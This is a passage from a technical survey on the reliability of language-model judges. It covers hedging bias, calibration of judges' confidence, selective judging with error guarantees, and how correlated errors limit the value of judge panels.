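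| Judge | Correct answers passed, plain → hedged | Incorrect answers rejected, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% |

Four of the five judges became stricter when an answer was hedged, while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. Hedging hardly affected human graders, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, although each group graded only 100 answers. The size of the effect also depended on which answers were judged. On another 1,000 answers, written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o's pass rate for correct answers fell by only 6.6 points when they were hedged.

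Expressions of certainty affected GPT-4o much less. It passed 91.2% of the correct GPT-4 answers when they included such an expression, compared with 92.7% of the plain versions.

These rates can change the conclusion of a calibration test. Suppose a calibrated model hedges every answer it is 50% confident in. With GPT-4o's rates for plain answers, the model's measured accuracy on those answers would be 55%, so it would look slightly underconfident. With GPT-4o's rates for hedged answers, the measured accuracy would be 43%, so the model would look overconfident.

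Hedging can even look informative when it isn't. If a model is right 80% of the time and hedges half its answers at random, GPT-4o as judge would pass about 78% of the plain answers and 61% of the hedged ones. An evaluator who trusted these verdicts would conclude that the model hedges when it is more likely to be wrong.

Judges that penalise hedging also distort comparisons between models. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8%. A model trained on such preferences could learn to sound certain whether or not it is likely to be right. Different prompts helped some judges but didn't solve the problem. An evaluator could instead remove the expressions of confidence before giving the answer to the judge.

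The judges in EMBER date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B when they scored answers to job-interview questions. For example, the 8B model gave a 1, its lowest reported mark, to a candidate who said "I try to take it constructively" about feedback from teammates. But its stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer, so such examples are weaker evidence than EMBER's matched pairs.

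Even after hedges are removed, a judge's errors can still be linked to confidence through answer length. A common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. Some automatic graders that count words shared with a reference answer also penalise length. When an evaluator uses such a grader to test this confidence measure, the measure appears to predict correctness partly because it and the grade both depend on length. Santilli and colleagues found that length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness according to such graders, but ranked last when language models did the grading. Language-model judges also agreed with people more than the other graders did on 450 answers.

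Ilia and Aziz tested seven confidence measures using human labels and automatic judges, including language models and word-matching programs. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, the best measure was the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 according to human labels. Under the judges that agreed best with people, its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11, while that of the worst measure fell by 0.07 from 0.69. Ilia and Aziz conclude that judges' errors lower the scores of the most informative measures the most.

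Errors unrelated to confidence would produce some of this pattern, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and lower the best measure's the most. But they can't explain why a measure would improve. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the same kind of question, the worst measure's AUROC rose from 0.67 to an average of 0.96 under the least accurate judges. With only 100 answers, chance may have contributed, but a rise this large suggests that the judges' errors depended on something that also affected the measure. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking a judge against human labels specifically for evaluating confidence, because two judges with similar overall accuracy can rank the same measures differently.

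### What can be checked without correct labels?

A judge can detect some miscalibration without knowing which answers are correct. If a question has four options and exactly one is right, the probabilities a model assigns to them should add up to 100%. Suppose they add up to 200%. The model's average confidence in an option is then 50%, but only one option in four is correct, so the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points on average.

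Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used this check on six open models. They presented each of the four options as the answer to a question and asked the model how confident it was that it was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as coming from the user. On average, the model's confidence across the four options totaled between 198% and 315% for its own replies, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

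So the models were overconfident in both versions, but more so when an answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a description such as "high" or "very low". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

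Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having written an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That could be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers chose it. Both versions used the same question and proposed answer, so at least one of the two confidence figures had to be wrong. The totals show that both were too high on average.

They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. This lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average in the multiple-choice test. Three quarters of the options in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. But the change also lowered the average ECE by 6 to 18 points on three other sets of questions, including arithmetic problems and questions without listed options.

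Repeated answers make a similar check possible when a question has no fixed options. Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It answers 1887 six times and 1891 four times, and states 95% confidence every time. The two years can't both be right, so at most six of the ten answers are correct. In general, when only one answer can be right, a model's accuracy on a question can't exceed the share of its most common answer. If its average confidence over many questions is higher than the average of these shares, the model is overconfident, whatever the correct answers are.

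With longer answers, someone first has to decide which ones mean the same thing, and a language model can do this. Semantic confidence, one of seven measures that Ilia and Aziz tested, is the share of ten sampled responses that don't contradict the answer being evaluated. When checked against human labels, it was the best of the seven in three of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and the worst in two. The spread of repeated answers is therefore not a consistently better guide to correctness than the confidence a model states.

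Both checks can reveal overconfidence, but a model that passes them isn't necessarily calibrated. A model can assign 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, and its probabilities will still add up to 100%. It may also give the same wrong answer every time, as the models tested by Pawar and colleagues often did.

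## Does a judge know when its own verdict is wrong?

The judge in the running example gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 answers. If its confidence were lower on those 20 than on the other 80, a developer could accept the confident verdicts and have a person check the rest. This can't work when a right and a wrong output produce the same observation, because the judge's confidence is then also the same, apart from chance. In other cases, how well it works depends partly on how the developer measures confidence.

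| Measure | How it works | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks for a percentage along with the verdict | Text only |
| Repeated verdicts | The judge runs several times, often ten, and confidence is the share of runs that gave the majority verdict | Text only, at several times the cost |
| Token probability | The probability of the chosen verdict, such as "A", divided by the total for "A" and "B" | An interface that returns token probabilities |
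| Probe | A small classifier reads the judge's internal activity and predicts whether the verdict is right | The internal activity, and verdicts already labelled right or wrong |

Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of a judge's confidence when the judge reasons before it answers. The judge has usually chosen a response by the end of its written reasoning, so the probability of its verdict may be close to 1 even if a second run would have argued for the other response.

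*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot responses, the AUROC was 0.550 for stated confidence, barely better than chance, and 0.642 for token probabilities. Jung and colleagues then ran the judge five times, each time showing it five choices made by a different human annotator, and averaged the token probabilities. The AUROC rose to 0.723, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 22 points to 10. Examples with randomly assigned choices did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 11 points, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt.

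Asking a judge for a percentage can give a better-calibrated estimate of its confidence than repeating the verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9 points when it reasoned and then stated its confidence, 13 when confidence was taken from token probabilities, and 14 when it was taken from ten repeated verdicts. Using thirty repetitions instead of ten reduced the error by less than a point. The labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing different people, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with humans.

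### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 judges how confident they were in their verdicts on the difficult response pairs of JudgeBench. The table shows seven of the judges. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the upper limit on a judge's average stated confidence. The average equals this limit if the judge was overconfident at every confidence level.

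| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 83.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 94.5% |

For 13 of the 14 judges, the last figure lies between 82% and 95%, while accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The weak judges seem to have stated about as much confidence as the strong ones, so the better-calibrated judges are mainly the more accurate ones. Other measures of confidence didn't fix the poor calibration. GPT-4o's ECE was 47 points with repeated verdicts and 45 with token probabilities.

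The table probably exaggerates overconfidence in a single verdict. The 20% accuracy is well below guessing, which suggests that the study used JudgeBench's scoring rule, where contradictory verdicts on the same pair count as wrong. Under that rule, a judge that flipped a coin and reported 50% confidence would have an ECE of 25 points.

### What a probe adds

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on several open models. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the judge's internal activity at the last token, with weights chosen to minimise the Brier score. Training requires labels for whether each verdict was right. The researchers took these from a dataset of about 10,200 pairs with human preferences and 12,700 pairs with objectively correct and incorrect responses, and kept part of it for testing. The table gives the ECE in points for two judges.

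| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Repeated verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, held-out correctness pairs | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, held-out correctness pairs | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The probes were much better calibrated on pairs like those they were trained on, and fairly well calibrated on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate, the probes were underconfident and did worse than asking the judge for its confidence. Radharapu and colleagues argue that such caution is desirable in medicine or law. Stated confidence may do well on RewardBench only because high confidence suits easy pairs, and the probes may have learned how hard their training pairs were. If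 so, neither method would adapt when the difficulty changes.

The results also depend heavily on the test procedure. The Llama judge's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 14.5 points on JudgeBench here, while Tian and colleagues measured 47 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Does a correction carry over to another task?

A developer can also leave the judge alone and correct its numbers. If s is the judge's stated probability that an answer is correct and q the corrected one, two common corrections are

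temperature scaling: logit(q) = logit(s) / T

Platt scaling: logit(q) = a × logit(s) + b

where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), and labelled cases determine T, a and b. Temperature scaling with T above 1 moves every score towards 50%. Platt scaling can also shift all scores up or down.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They used 13 judges and eight tasks, including arithmetic, coding and summarisation. Their main experiment tested eight small judges on every ordered pair of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

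| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from the seven other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the task being judged helped more than 24 from a different task. The improvements are less impressive given that the starting Brier score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The best correction in the table reaches 0.243, so it may have done little more than remove unjustified confidence. Platt scaling fitted on another task is riskier, probably because its shift b reflects how often answers to that task were correct.

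Using a stronger judge didn't make it safer to reuse a confidence correction from another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on one task made confidence scores worse in 55% of transfers to another, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task lowered the Brier score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but it was the only frontier judge tested. Each task had only 40 questions, so results for individual transfers are noisy.

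The difference in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted whether a correction would transfer from one to the other. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or an assumption about it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two tasks that look identical to the judge, where 25% of answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method must report the same probability for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points on one of them.

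A correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can't make wrong verdicts easier to identify, but it can change which answers are accepted. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse by their measure.

### Selective judging

A developer who only needs to know which verdicts to accept can set the threshold directly on labelled cases. The confidence scores then don't have to be calibrated, as long as they tend to be higher for right verdicts. Jung and colleagues do this for pairwise comparisons, with the choice of most human annotators as the correct label:

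1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it.
2. Run the judge on labelled cases (they used 500) and record each verdict and its confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the n cases above it and the k wrong verdicts among them, and find the largest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have probability δ.
4. If this upper bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
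5. Accept new verdicts above the threshold. Send the other cases to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and leave whatever remains to a person.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If 12 of the 200 verdicts above a threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 27 of the 300 verdicts above a lower threshold are wrong, the observed rate is 9%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so that threshold fails. Even if the judge makes no errors, a threshold needs at least 22 labelled cases above it to pass, or 230 if α is 1%.

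The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases,

P(verdict matches the human majority | judge accepts the case) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee assumes that the labelled and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It covers the average over accepted verdicts, so an overall error rate of 10% could be 2% for one evaluated model and 18% for another. It also concerns agreement with people, who can be wrong. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, the judge and every annotator preferred a biography of Nikola Tesla that called him "she".

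On conversations from Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement with people and used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in turn. The system accepted 63.2% of cases (its coverage) and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. On summaries, with a target of 90%, the system's coverage was 55.7% and it met the target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4 Turbo alone, using the observed error rate instead of its upper bound, had similar coverage (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

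Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the procedure with other judges and a target of 85%. It met the target in about 90% of splits on two datasets, but in only 73.6% on summaries and 46.9% on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute the shortfall to the assumption that higher confidence means fewer errors, which doesn't always hold in their data. Training a small network to rank verdicts by confidence raised the two low rates to 79.2% and 51.6%.

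The assumption can't fully explain the failures, because the guarantee for a single judge doesn't depend on it. The procedure can end at a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. A poor ranking should therefore lower coverage without affecting the guarantee. Some failures may be due to chance, since a finite test set can miss the target even when the true error rate meets it, but chance is unlikely to explain a success rate of 46.9%.

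The method also works for factual correctness. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge search the web when its confidence in its first verdict falls below the threshold, then judge again with a second threshold. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3 14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without searching. The basic version of the method tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the one with the highest coverage. However, the proof covers a pair fixed in advance, and the best of many pairs may have passed by luck. The paper therefore also reports a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs.

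### When the data change

Suppose 90% of accepted verdicts are on short answers, and 5% of those verdicts are wrong. The other 10% are on long answers, and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 7.5%. If half of next month's accepted verdicts are on long answers, the overall error rate rises to 17.5%, although neither the judge nor the threshold has changed.

Some changes do less damage. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using some models' outputs and tested them on the outputs of others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of splits. Coverage was 72.1% at a target of 80%, 55.4% at 85% and 31.8% at 90%. Both sets of outputs were responses to the same kind of user request, so this was a fairly mild test.

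*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested harsher changes on small models that choose from a list of options, a simpler task than most judging. Depending on the model, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when confidence came from a classifier trained to predict errors, and in 5 to 15 tests when confidence was the probability of the chosen option. One of the changes removes the correct option from the list, which makes every answer wrong, so only abstaining every time could keep the error rate down.

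Monitoring can give some warning. Saeed and colleagues detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of correct options by tracking how often the model chose each option. The equivalent for a judge would be tracking its pass rate, but that could also change because the evaluated model has improved, and new labels are the only way to tell.

### Abstention can distort a comparison of models

In the running example, the judge's passes are right more often than its rejections, so a developer might accept only the passes. The evaluated model would then score 100%, because every rejection would have been discarded.

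A comparison of two models can be misleading even if every accepted verdict is right. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts all its verdicts on A but abstains on 40 of B's answers, 20 correct and 20 incorrect. Of the remaining 60, 50 are correct, so B appears 83% accurate and A 70%.

In Jung and colleagues' data, the system tended to abstain on cases where annotators agreed less. An average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases it judged. A model that produces more contestable outputs will therefore have more of them left out of its score. The share left out can be large. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) allowed judges of multimodal responses to answer "N/A", and GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so for nearly half the cases in one category of deliberately altered examples. The benchmark leaves these cases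 out of the score and reports their share separately.

Reporting the share of unjudged answers at least lets a reader work out the possible range of a model's accuracy. Model B has 50 answers judged correct, 10 judged incorrect and 40 unjudged, so its true accuracy lies between 50% and 90%, too wide a range to rank it against A. To narrow the range, a person has to label the unjudged answers or a random sample of them.

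## What can several judges reveal when no correct labels exist?

Suppose the judge in the running example passes 75% of model A's answers and 84% of model B's. If we knew its true positive rate (0.9) and true negative rate (0.4), we could work out that A is right 50% of the time and B 80%. Without correct labels, we don't know those rates, and other pairs of rates fit the same verdicts.

| True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
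|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 84% |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 87% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% | 30% |

Unlimited verdicts would make the two pass rates precise, but all four rows would still fit them, so the accuracies are not identifiable. B is ahead in every row except the last, where the judge passes wrong answers more often than right ones and a higher pass rate therefore means lower accuracy. If we can rule out that row, the ranking is identifiable.

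Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* for any two-level score under two assumptions. The judge's error rates must be constant across evaluated models, and they must be monotone, meaning that the better an answer truly is, the less likely the judge is to give it the lowest score. With two levels, errors are monotone when Youden's J is positive. Under both assumptions, the pass rate rises with accuracy, whatever the exact error rates are.

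The assumption that the judge's error rates are constant across models is more doubtful. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 70%, but B's mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge rejects 70% of B's wrong answers and only 40% of A's. If it passes 90% of each model's correct answers, it passes 78% of A's answers overall and 72% of B's, so the worse model scores higher. Fiedler's results for Mistral Large suggest that such differences occur in practice.

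Vossler and colleagues also prove a version that lets a judge treat its own answers differently from other models' answers. It requires at least two judges and four evaluated models. If both judges are among the four, each can score the two remaining models fairly. As long as those two have different pass rates, their scores determine the conversion between the judges' scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water determine the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. All four models can then be compared on one scale.

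### Scores with three or more levels

With three score levels, even the ranking of two models can remain undetermined. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each model as 1 (wrong), 2 (partly correct) or 3 (correct).

| Number of answers with score 1, 2 and 3 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| According to the judge | 50, 10, 40 | 45, 30, 25 |
| In truth, if the judge makes no mistakes | 50, 10, 40 (average 1.9) | 45, 30, 25 (average 1.8) |
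| In truth, if the judge gives half of all partly correct answers a 1 | 40, 20, 40 (average 2.0) | 15, 60, 25 (average 2.1) |

A is better if the judge is perfect, but B is better if the judge is harsh on partly correct answers. The harsh judge still meets both assumptions, because it treats both models alike and is less likely to give a 1 to better answers. The ranking changes because B has more partly correct answers, so the harshness penalizes it more.

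Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges. But other comparisons are more reliable. A model that gets mostly 3s is very probably better than one that gets mostly 1s, even if the judge's errors vary somewhat.

To test how fragile real rankings are, they fitted a statistical model that allows a judge's error rates to differ between evaluated models, and gradually increased the difference allowed. On three of five benchmarks (GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval), the final ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking under constant error rates. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems on which the models had similar scores, which makes them easy to reorder. It fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, which marks answers only right or wrong. MT-Bench uses more levels, so the number of levels alone doesn't determine how fragile a ranking is.

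Ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty about error rates. When Vossler and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling the data, the intervals contained the true rank of only 56% of models on GPQA and 37% on Omni-MATH. Their method, which treats the error rates as uncertain, raised those figures to 89% and 74%. It did little to improve the ranking itself. On GPQA, its ranking had a correlation of 0.916 with the true ranking, compared with 0.922 for a simple average of the judges' scores.

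### Learning from agreement

These proofs use only how often each judge gives each score. How often several judges pass the same answer is further information, and it can be enough to determine their error rates. Suppose three judges' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. The covariance between two judges' verdicts is then

a × (1 − a) × J₁ × J₂,

where a is the evaluated model's accuracy and J₁ and J₂ are the judges' values of J. The verdicts supply three pass rates, three covariances and the share of answers that all three judges pass. These seven measurements are enough to find the seven unknowns, which are two error rates per judge and the model's accuracy, provided that the judges are better than chance. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates such quantities from verdicts alone.

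How much the judges' agreement reveals depends on the independence assumption. Three judges that agree on every answer could all be perfect, or they could be copies of one mediocre judge. In the running example, a pass is 1.5 times as likely for a correct answer as for an incorrect one (0.9 / 0.6). Nine passes from independent judges of this quality would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 80% to 99.4%, but nine from copies of one judge would raise it only to 86%, the same as a single pass.

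### How many votes is a panel worth?

Real panels lie between these extremes. If the errors of n judges all have the same variance and the same correlation ρ with one another, the average of their errors has a variance (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single judge. For m independent judges, this factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

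Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 therefore count as 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate between nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He recorded a 1 for each judge's wrong verdicts and a 0 for its right ones, then computed the correlation between these records (the phi coefficient), which the formula requires. Three of the four tasks test reading, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and use the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. The fourth is RewardBench.

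| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best single judge did better than the panel. A developer without correct labels wouldn't know which judge that was, so this result isn't a reason for them to drop the panel.

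Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than divided ones, but far less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made their errors independently. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

Some of these errors may be on MNLI items with no clear answer, since people often disagree about those items too, but this can't explain all of the errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and RewardBench's labels don't come from such a poll. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Much of the rest could come from items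 that are easy for people but hard for language models in general.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

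### Agreement on the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

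These percentages can't go into the formula for effective votes. On questions with two options, two models that are both wrong always choose the same option, so the percentage would be 100% even if their errors were unrelated. Kohli's correlation measures whether two judges are wrong on the same items, while Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Both kinds of overlap hurt a panel that votes among several options. A minority of correct votes can still win if the wrong votes are split among several options, but not if the wrong votes all go to one.

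Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. Errors in the answer key may contribute, because two models that both give the true answer when the key is wrong appear to share a mistake. Some of the overlap has no known cause. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

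Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those related to it, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Such a judge doesn't have constant error rates, so the proof that verdicts determine the ranking doesn't apply to it.

### When dependence is informative

Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective from about 2.2 effective votes. His tests support this, since Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. But the formula for effective votes describes an average of the judges' errors, and a rule that uses the pattern of votes can do better.

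If two judges each pass half of all correct outputs and half of all incorrect ones, neither judge's verdicts alone can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. But if the judges always agree on correct outputs and always disagree on incorrect ones, comparing their verdicts shows whether each output is correct.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove a general result of this kind. They write each of K verdicts as +1 for a pass or −1 for a rejection, with S as their sum, and assume that

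P(verdicts | label) ∝ exp(β S² / 2K),

where β depends on the correct label. Reversing every verdict leaves S² unchanged, so each judge passes half the outputs under either label. If β is below 1, a large panel splits almost evenly. If β is 1.5, about 93% of the judges give the same verdict, which is a pass or a rejection equally often.

Suppose β is 1.5 for correct outputs and below 1 for incorrect ones. If we label an output correct whenever the panel is lopsided in either direction, the error rate approaches zero as the panel grows. If we instead treat the judges as independent, the verdicts give us no information, so we always pick the more common label. With 80% of outputs correct, that label is wrong 20% of the time, however many judges we use.

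Real judges are rarely this uninformative individually, but the result also holds for some panels whose members are all better than chance. Suppose about 60% of the judges reject a typical wrong answer, while 93% pass most correct answers. One correct answer in five, however, is unconventional, and 93% of the judges reject it for the same mistaken reason. A rule that assumes the judges are independent counts this near-unanimous rejection as decisive evidence that the answer is wrong. If the rule instead accounts for this pattern, it passes the answer, because wrong answers typically divide the panel more evenly.

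In a smaller example in the paper, two judges vote for label 1 and a third votes for label 0. The probability that the correct label is 0 is 96%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability to label 1. The example is somewhat artificial, because two of the three judges usually vote for the wrong label and this combination of votes occurs in only about one case in 400.

### Where could knowledge of the pattern come from?

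The verdicts alone can't show how many outputs are correct. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of outputs. Then 80% of the outputs are correct if agreement is a sign of correctness, but only 20% are if it is a sign of error. Choosing between these interpretations requires outside information.

One approach is to assume a form for the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues assume that it works through pairs of judges, and they estimate the strength of each pair's connection from unlabelled verdicts. Their procedure alternates between estimating the probable labels and estimating the connections. They tested it on three tasks with six judges and used the known labels to measure its accuracy.

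| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same dependence for both labels | Different dependence for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Most of the gain on two of the tasks came from recognising redundant judges, without using differences between the patterns for the two labels. The ICML 2026 poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues reports gains of 6 to 10 points with a larger panel. But the proofs assume the true pattern is known and don't guarantee that the fitting procedure will find it.

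Developers could also consider which company made each judge, but a shared developer is a weak guide to shared errors. The poster says that models from the same family were consistently more strongly connected than models from different families, yet in its own figures two DeepSeek models had a connection of 0.098 on summaries, slightly below the average of 0.111 between families. Kohli's differences between companies were also small.

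The most direct way to learn how judges vote on right and wrong outputs is to observe them on cases with correct labels. Seven judges that pass or reject an output can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and many of them will be rare or absent in a small sample. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares a table with a separate estimate for every pattern against simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of the verdicts. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In simulated data where the label depended on a combination of six verdicts, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew. The table is therefore worth using only when the correct label depends on such a combination and there are enough labels to learn it.

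### Should weak judges stay on the panel?

Labels also change which judges are worth keeping. On a yes-or-no question, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once we know to reverse its verdicts, so someone with an answer key who keeps only the most accurate judges may discard useful information. More generally, an ideal rule for combining verdicts can ignore a useless judge, so adding a judge can't make the rule's predictions worse on average.

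In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested this on four sets of response pairs. Half of each set supplied correct labels for weighting the judges and calibrating their combined probability, and the other half was used for testing. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. On RewardBench 2, a panel of 174 reward models (models trained to score responses) scored 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. The full panel also beat the top five on the other three sets, by smaller margins. Without calibration, removing weak judges sometimes gave better results.

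The scores are surprisingly good. On JudgeBench, the full panel scored 0.016, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct answer, although o3-mini chose correctly in only 81% of these pairs when Tan and colleagues tested it. Calibration could produce such scores even without good judges if, for instance, the better response nearly always came first in the data. Li's comparison would be more convincing if it were repeated on datasets where each position is correct equally often.

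### Scoring reports by the information they share

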